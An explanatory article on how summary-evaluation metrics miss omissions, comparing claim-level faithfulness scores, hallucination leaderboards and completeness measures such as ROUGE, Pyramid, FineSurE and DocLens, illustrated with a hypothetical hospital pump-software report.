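# Omission in the evaluation of summary faithfulness

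## What counts as an omission in a summary?

An omission is the absence from a summary of something in the original that its reader needed. It is one of the two basic ways a summary can fail, along with making a statement that the original does not support. A summary can be correct in every sentence and still mislead the reader by leaving out the one finding that mattered. The problem is old, but computer scientists have taken it up because language models now summarize meetings, news and scientific papers in great numbers, and hospitals have begun to use them for patients' records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) studies omissions in summaries of patients' records.

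The source is the document, conversation or record that someone has summarized. A claim is one statement in the summary, small enough for a checker to judge it true or false against the source. "The trial ran for eight weeks on two wards" contains two claims. If the source contradicts a claim or does not contain it, the claim is unsupported, and people who work on language models usually call it a hallucination. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the claims in the summary. A faithful summary can still be false if it repeats a mistake in the source.

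These terms all start from what is in the summary, but finding an omission requires starting from the source. The unit there is the key fact, a short statement of one piece of source content that a good summary should convey. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024), a method for scoring summaries with a language model, limits a key fact to one concise sentence with at most two or three entities. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) describes an entity as a salient concept, object or named item, such as a person or a place. The limit keeps checking simple, because a statement that small is usually either fully in the summary or missing from it.

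A hypothetical hospital has tested new software for its infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs into a vein at a set rate. Its report on the trial contains ten key facts, one of which is that two alarms failed to sound.

### A reader, a purpose and a length

Every summary leaves things out, so an absence is not in itself an error. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined the task as "content reduction by selection and/or generalisation on what is important in the source". Sparck Jones thought the general-purpose summary was an illusion, and argued that a summary should suit its purpose as well as its source. Its purpose includes the situation in which people will use it, who they are and what they will do with it. In the pump report, the licence fee is a detail to the head of nursing and possibly the main point to the finance office. The alarms matter to almost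 anyone who has a say in whether the hospital keeps the software.

Whether a missing fact counts as an omission also depends on the summary's length. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, the questions that a summary of a research paper might answer. The highest rating was for questions that the summary should answer first, and the second-lowest was for information that the rater would include "if there is room". A two-sentence summary can fairly leave out such information, but the omission is harder to excuse in a full-page summary.

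Medicine has a published checklist of what the abstract, or short summary, of a clinical trial should include. Doctors often read only the abstract and may treat patients based on it. Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues (2008), in *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, surveyed journal editors, clinicians and methodologists about 27 candidate items over three rounds, and drew up the checklist from the results. They found that 250 to 300 words were enough to cover every item on it. The checklist includes harms, and Hopewell and colleagues warn that an abstract without the side effects could seriously mislead. They also ask authors to state explicitly when no important harm occurred, because otherwise a reader of the abstract alone cannot tell a trial without harms from a trial whose authors left the harms out.

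Trial authors sometimes leave harms out of their abstracts. Hopewell and colleagues cite a count of 107 trials with data on adverse events in the full publication, of which only 66 mentioned harms in the title or abstract. *Evaluating the completeness of the reporting of abstracts*, a later review of trials in ten nursing journals, found that harms were still among the poorly reported items. The omission is therefore not new or unique to machine summaries, and publishing a list of what to include has not eliminated it.

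To detect omissions automatically, researchers must define what a summary needs to include, and their definitions differ. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) use a reference summary, usually written by a person, as the standard. An omission is anything in the reference that is missing from the summary being tested. In one of their examples, two friends, Adam and Karen, talk about a third, May. According to the reference, they are worried that May suffers from depression, and Karen will ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice. The model's summary opens by stating that May is depressed, and it mentions Karen's friend but not the friend's profession. Zou and colleagues mark three omissions: Adam, the worry and the psychologist. Omitting the worry seems the most serious, because it makes the friends' fear look like a diagnosis.

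Lin and colleagues count a sentence in the patient's record as omitted if it belongs in the summary but the summary does not cover it. A sentence belongs if a clinician would probably have included its content, judging by what clinicians put into thousands of earlier summaries. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests how models present evidence to people making a decision, and counts a fact as material if it could plausibly affect that decision. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines news previews, which consist of a headline and its picture. It defines a preview as misleading by omission when it leaves a substantially different impression from the full article.

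The definitions of Giannouris and colleagues and Li and colleagues come closest to the ordinary sense of "omission", because they start with a person who has something to decide or understand. A program can more easily use a reference summary or an archive of past summaries, but whatever earlier writers habitually left out will then look dispensable, whether or not it was. People also disagree about who should decide what a reader needed.

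### Four things that can go missing

The simplest omission is a missing point. If a trial finds that a drug eased pain and caused two strokes, but the summary reads only "The drug eased pain", the summary omits the strokes. Readers are unlikely to notice because the remaining statement is still true. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about scholarly papers, experts worried that users who had not read a paper closely would never know that the model had ignored an important section.

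A summary can also omit a qualifier, a word or phrase that limits a claim. For example, it might say "The board approved the merger" when the board approved it subject to a regulator's review. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) give a real example in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. The abstract of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, concluded that either of two weekly doses beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this as a statement that the drug is an effective and safe option for controlling blood sugar in such patients. The summary omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. It also adds the claim that the drug is safe, which does not appear in the conclusion that Peters and Chin-Yee quote.

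The dulaglutide sentence shows that dropping a qualifier can come close to making an unsupported claim, and researchers differ on where to draw the line. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of hallucination, names the omission of qualifiers as an error and gives "may acquire" versus "will acquire" as its example. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) recognizes that some summary sentences missing important qualifications or key background cannot be clearly judged either way. A workable test is whether the shortened sentence still follows from the source. If the source says a board approved a merger subject to review, it follows that the board approved the merger, so leaving out the review is an omission. If the source says a firm may buy a rival, a summary saying that it will is making an unsupported claim.

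A summary can omit one side of a dispute. If residents welcomed a bridge and shopkeepers fought it, a summary that says only "Residents welcomed the bridge" leaves out the shopkeepers' opposition. A side can also be partly lost. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, describes a summary of the coverage when Paul Manafort, once Donald Trump's campaign chairman, went to jail. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning perspectives each made up a third of the input, but the left's share of the summary was 11% and the right's was 56%. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier research for the concern that systems that summarize opinions may suppress minority views.

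The last kind of omission is a missing link between two facts that are both present. "Complaints rose in March. The office began to count phone calls" is a poor summary if complaints rose only because the office began to count phone calls. *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) finds this problem even in summaries that a program assembles by copying passages word for word. One of its examples is a news article that opens with the fact that most people who try to climb Everest fail to reach the top. The article then describes the thousands of pounds of trash that climbers leave behind and an Indian army team that plans to collect some of it. The sentence about the team begins "That's why". One system copied the opening and the sentence about the team but skipped the trash, so the army seems to be going because climbers fail. Another system put the deaths of more than 200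 climbers next to a fragment about cleaning up the trash, so they seem to have died cleaning up rather than trying to climb the mountain.

Human checkers examined 1,600 such summaries from 16 systems and found at least one fault in 30.3% of them. Most of the faults were missing context, such as a "he" with nobody to refer to. False connections like the two above were rarer. In 3.9% of the summaries a word referred to the wrong thing, and 1.1% had a false join between passages. A further 4.9% misled in some other way, such as through biased selection. These systems are older than today's language models, so the rates don't describe current systems. The result still shows that a summary can mislead even when every word in it comes from the source.

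True sentences can mislead in this way because readers fill gaps. They tend to take a claim as general when its condition is missing. A view looks uncontested when no opposing view is mentioned, and readers may judge whether two neighbouring sentences are connected from their order alone. *RCMN* (2026), a study of misleading public discourse, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation that a message encourages and the one that the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are literally true. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives the example of an article that reports that a drug proved effective in clinical trials but omits that the trial had 30 participants, lasted two weeks and was funded by the manufacturer.

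A missing point is different, because "dosing errors fell" would not give anyone a false belief about alarms. This difference is important in American securities law. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (Sotomayor, 2024), the Supreme Court considered a rule that forbids leaving out a material fact when the omission makes "statements made" misleading. The Court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. According to the legal publisher JD Supra, the Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

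A lost qualifier, side or link resembles the dessert example. Leaving out the failed alarms is more than mere silence, though, because someone who presents a text as a summary of a trial is giving an account of it, unlike the child who keeps quiet about his afternoon. The reader can reasonably assume that the summary leaves out nothing as serious as a failed alarm.

Some misleading summaries omit nothing. Giannouris and colleagues distinguish which facts a summary selects from how much space it gives them, how it orders them, whether it keeps their numbers and how it words them. Leaving out facts or numbers is omission. Problems with space, order and wording are faults of presentation, and a reader who checked only for missing content would not catch them. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the fact but makes the cost sound smaller.

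### Precision and recall

A summary can fail in precision or in recall, two terms from research on search engines. Precision is the share of a summary's statements that are correct, and recall is the share of the important information that it includes. A witness who correctly reports only that the thief was a man has perfect precision but very little recall. A witness who gives twenty details, half of them wrong, has much lower precision but may have covered everything the police wanted to know.

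For summaries, precision corresponds to faithfulness, and recall is called completeness, the share of the key facts that the summary conveys. Song and colleagues illustrate both with a three-sentence summary of a source with four key facts. Only one sentence is free of factual errors, so faithfulness is 33%. The summary conveys three of the four key facts, so completeness is 75%. Completeness can be higher than faithfulness because a sentence with an error may still convey a key fact.

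Precision and recall are each easy to satisfy alone. A summary that says only "The hospital tested new pump software" has perfect precision because that statement is true, and a copy of the entire source has perfect recall. To penalize such copying, Song and colleagues add conciseness, the share of the summary that conveys key facts rather than lesser detail. In their example, two of three sentences do. Checking precision requires only the summary and the source, but checking recall requires a list of what matters, which someone must draw up first.

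### The pump report and its three summaries

Suppose the hospital's head of nursing must decide whether to put the new software on every ward, and has time to read about ten short sentences. The table lists the report's ten key facts and shows which ones each of three summaries conveys.

| Key fact in the hospital's report | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital tested the software on two wards | yes | yes | yes |
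| The trial lasted eight weeks | yes | yes | yes |
| Dosing errors fell by a quarter | yes | yes | yes |
| Nurses set up each infusion faster | yes | yes | yes |
| Pump batteries lasted as long as before | yes | yes | yes |
| Most nurses preferred the new screen | yes | yes | no |
| Two alarms failed to sound | no | yes | yes |
| Installation took one night | no | yes | no |
| Training took half a day | no | yes | no |
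| The licence fee stays the same | no | no | no |

Summary A makes six claims, each conveying one key fact, and the hospital's report supports them all. It omits the alarms and three facts that are minor for this reader. Summary B conveys nine key facts, including the alarms. Its only unsupported claim is that a neighbouring hospital already uses the software, which the report doesn't mention. Summary C makes six claims, all supported, and one of them is about the alarms.

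A and C are equally long and equally accurate, and are identical except that a line about the failed alarms in C replaces the line in A about the nurses liking the screen. The head of nursing could confirm every claim in A against the report and still order the software for every ward without knowing about the failed alarms.

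## Why do most faithfulness metrics miss omissions?

Most faithfulness metrics miss omissions because they only check whether the source supports each statement in the summary. They never look for what the summary leaves out, so omitting the failed pump alarms does not affect Summary A's score.

### From summary to score

Usually, a person or program splits the summary into claims, finds the source passages relevant to each claim, decides whether those passages support it, and averages the verdicts.

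Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the procedure one of its best-known forms. They used it to check biographies by language models against Wikipedia, but the same steps work for a summary and its source. They split each text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, because whole sentences proved too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences at the time held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Applied to a summary, the score is a simple fraction:

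faithfulness = supported claims ÷ stated claims

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, uses the same fraction. The numerator and denominator both count facts in the summary. The source is used only to check those facts, and the number of key facts it contains doesn't enter the calculation. Min and colleagues also give every fact equal weight, so a correct claim that the pump trial lasted eight weeks counts as much as a correct claim that two alarms failed.

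Between 2020 and 2024 researchers automated these steps in several ways. One family relies on entailment models, which are programs trained to tell whether one text follows from another. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, cut the documents into sentences, had an entailment model score pairs of sentences, and combined the scores. AlignScore, from 2023, compares larger pieces. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it, the program cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the summary into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence, and averages those. For a summary with n sentences:

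score = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ a(sᵢ, cⱼ)

Here sᵢ is a sentence of the summary, cⱼ is a chunk of the source, and a is the model's estimate of how well the chunk supports the sentence. Suppose one chunk of the hospital's report describes only the failed alarms. That chunk is not the best match for any sentence in Summary A, so deleting it from the report would not change the summary's score.

*MiniCheck* (2024) trained small models to catch realistic factual errors written by GPT-4. The best of these models matched GPT-4's accuracy as a judge at a four-hundredth of the cost. The method still checks the statements in a generated text against the source, one by one.

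A second family of metrics, including QAGS and FEQA (both from 2020), generates questions from the summary, answers them using both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. Summary A would yield "How long did the trial last?", and the answer from both texts would be eight weeks. It would not yield a question about alarms, because it doesn't mention them. QuestEval, a later method, also generates questions from the source.

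In FRANK, a 2021 typology of summary errors, annotators label each faulty sentence by what is wrong with it, such as a wrong name or material from outside the article. Min and colleagues categorized 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a search-based system. In a third of the cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the fact, and in others the statement was subjective or irrelevant. All these categories describe faults in what a text states, so annotators can't use them to label a fact that the text leaves out.

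Stronger language models now do much of the judging, but that does not help detect omissions. Even a perfect judge would confirm all six claims in Summary A and give it full marks.

Checking sentences one at a time also misses some of the false connections in the Everest summaries, because a copied sentence matches its original even when a different sentence comes before it.

### What deletion does to the score

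The claim-level formula gives the three pump summaries these scores:

| Summary | Supported claims | Stated claims | Faithfulness | Reports the failed alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 100% | no |
| B | 9 | 10 | 90% | yes |
| C | 6 | 6 | 100% | yes |

Summary A scores higher than Summary B and the same as Summary C. B's claim about the neighbouring hospital is a fault and could make the head of nursing too confident. A phone call to that hospital would reveal it, but Summary A gives the head of nursing no reason to call anyone.

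Deleting more claims from Summary A doesn't lower its score. Without the nurses' preference it scores 5/5, and with the batteries removed too it scores 4/4. Cut down to "The hospital tested the software on two wards", it still scores 1/1. Any summary whose claims are all supported keeps a perfect score until no claims are left. The score is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the metric needs a separate rule for that case. Min and colleagues exclude responses in which a model declined to answer. They acknowledge that their score measures precision and not recall, and that a model that answers less often or states fewer facts may score higher.

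A faithfulness metric should encourage some deletions. If B drops the neighbouring hospital, its score rises from 9/10 to 9/9 and the summary improves. But a writer who knew which claims were wrong would not have made them. At best, the writer can estimate how likely each claim is to be right. The expected score is then the average of those probabilities over the claims stated, so adding a claim less certain than the current average lowers the expected score. The writer therefore maximizes it by stating only the safest claim, or several that are equally safe.

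Suppose the writer is 99% sure that the trial lasted eight weeks but only 90% sure of having understood the alarm failures, which the hospital describes in a technical appendix. A summary that states only the length of the trial has an expected score of 0.99, while one that states both facts has an expected score of 0.945. The formula has no term for the importance of the alarm failures, so nothing offsets the lower score.

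A cautious writer probably doesn't drop claims at random. Min and colleagues found that errors were more common in biographies of obscure people and towards the end of a biography, so cutting a biography short would tend to raise its score. In a summary, the risky claims are probably the ones with exceptions, conditions or technical detail, and some of those will be what the reader most needs.

This argument describes an incentive that models do not always follow. Of the three systems that Min and colleagues compared by hand, the one with the best score also wrote the most. PerplexityAI averaged 40.8 facts per biography and scored 71.5%, while InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, averaged 26.3 facts and scored 42.5%. That is roughly 29 supported facts per biography for PerplexityAI and 11 for InstructGPT. Only PerplexityAI could search the web, which may explain both its accuracy and the length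 of its biographies. So readers cannot tell from a high faithfulness score alone whether a model leaves things out. This comparison is possible only because the paper also reports the number of facts.

The incentive becomes stronger when a benchmark passes a summary only if every claim has support. Under averaging, a summary with twenty claims, each 99% likely to be right, has the same expected score as a summary with one such claim. Under the all-or-nothing rule, if errors are independent, the chance of passing is 0.99 raised to the number of claims, which is about 94% for six claims and 82% for twenty. Every extra claim lowers the chance of passing, even when it is as safe as the rest. Of the pump summaries, A and C would pass and B would fail.

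### What the leaderboards count

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, has ranked language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. In late 2025 it launched a harder version of its leaderboard, with more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Each model summarizes each article, and Vectara's detector gives every summary a score between 0 and 1. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5, which count as hallucinations.

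At launch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Vectara credits with top-level reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%. The smaller model may have been more careful, or it may have stuck to the easier parts of each article, and the hallucination rates don't show which. Vectara found that rates were higher on complex articles than on simple ones and generally rose with article length, so a model could lower its rate by avoiding the harder material.

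Vectara's rules partly deal with outright refusals. The prompt allows a model to reply that it is unable to summarize a text, and such replies do not count towards the hallucination rate. Because a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, Vectara also publishes an answer rate. A model that would hallucinate on ten of every hundred articles could cut its rate from 10% to about 5.3% (5 in 95) by refusing five of those ten. It would still just qualify for Vectara's chart of the 25 best models at launch, which includes only models that answered at least 95% of the articles. Some real models have refused more often. An August 2025 copy of the older leaderboard, kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 sixth, with a hallucination rate of 1.1% and an answer rate of 89.5%.

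A model that answers but includes little information is harder to detect. The prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length and sets no minimum. Vectara does publish the average length of each model's summaries, which would expose a model that habitually wrote one sentence. On the older leaderboard, the two best models averaged 87 and 65 words. But readers can't tell from these averages what important information, if any, the shorter summaries left out, and two summaries of equal length can differ in the one fact that matters, as A and C do. Vectara's method never compares a summary with a list of what it should contain.

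Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark has a rule against inadequate answers. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 1,719 requests that people wrote about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. About 42% of the requests involve summarizing, and most of the others ask for particular facts, explanations or comparisons. Language models, called model judges, grade the responses and count a response as inaccurate if it contains even one unsupported claim.

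Jacovi and colleagues saw that short, evasive answers could do well under this rule, so they added a second check, in which model judges decide whether a response sufficiently addresses the request. A response that fails counts as inaccurate even if every word is supported. Google DeepMind (2024) stated the same principle in its announcement of the benchmark. In one example, the request is for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy according to a research report. The inadequate answer says that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, and that it has "some challenges too". A metric that checked only for support would pass this answer.

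According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, the check for inadequate answers lowered final scores in the first results by only 1% to 5%, but this was enough to change which model ranked first. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8 to 82.9 and fell behind a newer Gemini model. The check was deliberately lenient and failed a response only if all three model judges found it inadequate. The stated aim was to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on whether answers were supported.

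A more serious limit for detecting omissions is that the judges did not see the source document. The developers tested two versions of the instructions on 450 responses with known labels. One version gave the judge only the user's request and the response, and the other added the source document. All three judges did better without the document, so the developers chose that version. But a judge without the document cannot identify what a response left out. It can flag "some challenges too" as vague, but it cannot determine from the request and Summary A that any alarm failed.

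The judges weren't very accurate at this task either. With the chosen instructions, they agreed with the known labels 67% to 70% of the time. The published error rates imply that two-thirds of the responses had the same label, so a judge that always gave that label would have been right 67% of the time.

The check can still catch an omission when the request lists what the user wants. One request in the benchmark, about a study of pregnancy in older mothers, asks for the outcomes "across the three kinds of complications". A judge could notice, without opening the study, that an answer covers only two kinds. But the head of nursing is more likely to ask for a summary of the trial, and could not ask about failed alarms without already suspecting them.

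*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) updated the benchmark and made it one of four in a larger suite. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 now judge the responses, using revised instructions for checking support. The paper keeps the two-part approach and repeats the warning that models can "hack" this kind of metric with short answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score at launch, 74.2%. By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Roughly a quarter of the leading model's responses therefore failed, but the headline score does not separate those that made an unsupported claim from those that failed to address the request.

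### Was coverage supposed to be a separate score?

Defenders of these metrics can fairly reply that faithfulness is only one dimension of a good summary, and the metrics were designed to measure that dimension alone. A single score that combined faithfulness with coverage would be harder to interpret, and a developer who wants to fix hallucinations needs to know how often they happen. On this view, a separate evaluation should measure whether the summary covered what mattered.

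This seems right as a defence of the formula. Min and colleagues say from the title onwards that they measure factual precision, and they leave recall to future work. SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*, a third-party description of Vectara's project, notes that the leaderboard does not evaluate the overall quality of a summary. Anyone who reads these descriptions closely should see that a low hallucination rate doesn't mean a summary is complete.

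The reply also depends on a second score that these leaderboards mostly don't provide. Vectara publishes an answer rate and an average length, which are useful but don't measure which facts a summary conveys. FACTS Grounding checks adequacy, but only as a pass or a fail, and at least in the original version, the judges did this without seeing the document. Neither leaderboard reports what share of a source's key facts a model's summaries convey. Some research papers do better. Song and colleagues, for example, report completeness and conciseness alongside faithfulness. But a buyer who compares models on a public leaderboard will see a precise figure for faithfulness and no comparable figure for completeness.

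The FACTS suite itself contains a benchmark that scores both. It tests answers to questions about images, and for each question people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked the essential ones. A model judge then gives each answer two verdicts, one on whether it covers the essential facts and one on whether it avoids contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes on both. The results that Cheng and colleagues published include these:

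| Model | Free of contradictions | Covers the essential facts | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.0% | 58.3% | 41.8% |

GPT-5.1 is the best of these four models on contradictions alone but the worst on the combined score, because its answers more often lack something essential. Cheng and colleagues call the Gemini models more recall-oriented and the GPT models more precision-oriented. The models were answering questions about pictures, not summarizing documents, so they might rank differently on the pump report, but the results still show that counting omissions can reverse a ranking.

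Even this benchmark tolerates some omissions. When Cheng and colleagues tested the judge's coverage verdicts against human ones, they set the threshold at half of the essential facts to make sure that an answer included most of them. If the failed alarms were one of four essential facts in the pump report, a summary with the other three would pass.

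## How can missing content be scored?

Methods for scoring missing content differ mainly in how they list what a summary should contain. Some list words, and others list facts or questions. The list can come from a reference summary, from experts or from the source.

### Counting shared words

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of measures that compare a machine's summary with one or more human ones. The first two letters of the name stand for "recall-oriented". The measures in *ROUGE* count overlapping units, such as word pairs and longer sequences of words. With single words, the recall score is:

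ROUGE recall = reference words that also appear in the summary ÷ words in the reference

The denominator comes from the reference, so a summary loses points for what it leaves out. This improves on the faithfulness formula, whose denominator shrinks as the summary gets shorter.

Word overlap is a poor measure of content, though. Suppose the reference contains the sentence "Two alarms failed to sound during the trial". The summary "No alarms failed to sound during the trial" means the opposite but scores 88%, because it shares seven of the eight words. "A pair of warnings stayed silent" reports the failure but shares none of the words, so it scores zero. Every word also counts the same, so leaving out eight words about alarms lowers the score by as much as leaving out eight words about the installation.

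The score also depends heavily on who wrote the reference. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) compared several metrics with experts' ratings of news summaries for relevance, meaning the balance of important to excess information. With eleven references for each article, ROUGE correlated with the ratings at 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. With one reference, which is all that most large datasets provide, the correlation was 0.19.

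### From words to facts

In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method as a way around the wording problem. Several people summarize the same document, and an annotator breaks their summaries into content units. Each unit is one piece of information, however the writers phrased it. In a later article, *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown start from the fact that people choose different content when they summarize, and that the resulting summaries can be equally good. They use this variation to measure importance, giving a unit more weight the more writers include it.

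Suppose four people summarize the pump report. All four mention the fall in dosing errors, three mention the alarms and one mentions the licence fee, so these facts get weights of 4, 3 and 1. A summary with the dosing errors and the fee scores five points out of eight, while one with the dosing errors and the alarms scores seven. A plain count would give each summary two facts out of three. The method is laborious because somebody has to find several writers for every document and compare their summaries by hand.

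Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, simplified the method to build RoSE, a benchmark with about 22,000 human-scored summaries of news articles and dialogues. They break a single reference summary into "atomic content units". For each sentence, they write one unit for the main clause and one for each further fact, repeating only as much of the main clause as the fact needs to make sense. Crowdworkers then decide whether each unit is present in a machine's summary. The score is the fraction of units present, with all units counting equally.

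People agree more easily on a yes-or-no question about one small fact than on a verdict on a whole summary. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the crowdworkers reached 0.75, compared with 0.66 and 0.49 in two earlier collections. Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to read the articles and rate, from 1 to 5, how well each summary covered the important content. Averaged for each of 12 summarization systems, these ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with ratings from people who had not seen the articles. The crowdworkers' ratings had a correlation of −0.09 with the length-adjusted content-unit score. The raters seem to have judged mostly how good a summary looked, which cannot show whether it left something out.

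This doesn't prove that the content units were right. Each article's units came from a single reference summary, and crowdworkers rated the reference summaries below those of all four systems. Units taken from summaries that readers dislike may not be the best guide to what readers need.

In RoSE, single-word ROUGE ranked the 12 systems on CNN and Daily Mail articles much as the content units did, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The correlation was 0.47 for individual summaries and 0.09 for the pairs of systems closest in quality. So ROUGE can be used to distinguish a clearly better summarizer from a clearly worse one, but it is weak evidence about whether a particular summary left something out.

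### Matching key facts with a language model

Scoring with content units still requires people to list the units and check the summary for them. *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) fine-tunes one model on RoSE's handwritten units to extract units from a new reference, and uses a second trained model to look for them in the summary. FineSurE, by Song and colleagues, needs no special training because it prompts a general-purpose language model to do both tasks.

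The procedure begins with a list of key facts. Song and colleagues prefer a list written by humans, because people know what matters in their field, such as the symptoms and recommended treatment in a medical conversation or the customer's problem in a sales call. If there is no human list, a language model breaks the reference summary into at most 16 key facts. The automatic list therefore comes from somebody's summary rather than from the source itself.

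Next comes the matching. The model judge receives the key facts and the summary, whose sentences are numbered, but not the source. For each key fact, it answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a reader could infer the fact from the summary. If the answer is "Yes", it also gives the numbers of the sentences that convey the fact. The scores follow directly from these answers:

completeness = key facts that match at least one sentence ÷ all key facts

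conciseness = sentences that match at least one key fact ÷ all sentences

More formally, let K be the set of key facts, S the set of sentences, and E the set of matched pairs (k, s):

completeness = |{k : (k, s) ∈ E}| / |K|

conciseness = |{s : (k, s) ∈ E}| / |S|

A sentence may convey several key facts, and several sentences may convey the same fact. Each fact and each sentence counts only once, so repeating a fact does not raise completeness.

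Neither formula checks whether the summary's other claims are true. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* uses both scores to steer what a summarizer writes, but warns that they do not directly assess faithfulness. FineSurE uses a separate set of instructions to assess faithfulness.

Song and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 news summaries generated by 25 systems, for which earlier researchers had collected key facts and matches from human annotators. The table gives the correlation between each method's completeness scores for individual summaries and the human scores.

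| Method | Correlation with human completeness scores |
|---|---|
| FineSurE with human key facts | 0.69 |
| FineSurE with automatic key facts | 0.57 |
| ROUGE, single words | 0.48 |
| G-Eval | 0.31 |

G-Eval uses GPT-4 to rate the summary as a whole. It has no completeness rating, so Song and colleagues used the closest substitute. FineSurE also beat a version of G-Eval that they rewrote to rate completeness. Human annotators found eight of ten key facts in one news summary. FineSurE matched seven of them, while G-Eval gave the summary two points out of five.

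On individual key facts, FineSurE agreed with the human labels about as well as the annotators had agreed with each other (0.65 and 0.66). The judge in these tests was GPT-4 Turbo, and a newer model would probably match facts more accurately. But better matching would not fix a poor list of key facts. Switching from human to automatic key facts lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.57, which removed more than half of FineSurE's advantage over ROUGE.

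Separate scores also change which summarizer looks best. When Song and colleagues ran eight language models on 100 news articles, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most faithful, GPT-4 Turbo the most complete and GPT-4o the most concise.

In medicine, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DocLens*, had already used much the same idea to evaluate clinical notes and other medical texts. GPT-4 breaks a clinician's note into claims, and a model judge decides whether the machine's note supports each of them:

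claim recall = reference claims that the machine's note supports ÷ all reference claims

DocLens calculates recall the same way FineSurE calculates completeness, but from a more demanding list of claims. Xie and colleagues hold that every piece of information in a clinical note is essential, so they ask for claims that cover everything in the reference, without FineSurE's limit of 16. In place of conciseness, DocLens measures claim precision, the share of claims in the generated text that the reference supports. This can catch padding that FineSurE misses, because FineSurE counts a long sentence with one key fact and five trivial details as fully relevant, while DocLens lowers the score for each detail that the clinician left out.

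Xie and colleagues then asked medical experts to score pairs of notes for completeness, using only pairs that claim recall and a version of ROUGE recall had ranked differently. For the physical examination section, the correlation with the experts' scores was 0.79 for claim recall and 0.33 for ROUGE. For the diagnosis and treatment plan section, it was 0.73 for claim recall and −0.39 for ROUGE. This selection exaggerates the gap, because the two metrics agreed on most pairs, but the results show that claim recall is more reliable when they disagree. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for medical summaries with citations, keeps claim recall and adds a recall score for the citations.

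### Scoring the pump summaries

The table assumes that every claim is one sentence. The failed alarms have a weight of 5 and the other nine key facts have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 14.

| Summary | Completeness | Weighted completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no alarms) | 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/14 = 0.43 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| B (alarms, one unsupported claim) | 9/10 = 0.90 | 13/14 = 0.93 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
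| C (alarms) | 6/10 = 0.60 | 10/14 = 0.71 | 6/6 = 1.00 |

Completeness corrects one fault of the faithfulness score. Summary B ranks last on faithfulness but first on completeness, and a summary cut down to its safest sentence would score only 1/10 on completeness. But A and C get the same completeness score because each conveys six facts, regardless of which six. Conciseness doesn't separate them either. Only the weighted score accounts for the failed alarms, which C reports and A omits.

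The result depends on giving the alarms a weight of 5. Consider a fourth summary that conveys everything except the alarms. Its plain completeness is 0.90, above C's 0.60, but with the alarms weighted at 5 it scores 9/14, or 0.64, and falls below C. With a weight of 4 the two would tie, and with a weight of 3 the fourth summary would lead by 9/12 to 8/12. A weighted score can therefore rank summaries by what matters, but only after someone decides how much each fact matters, and people disagree about that.

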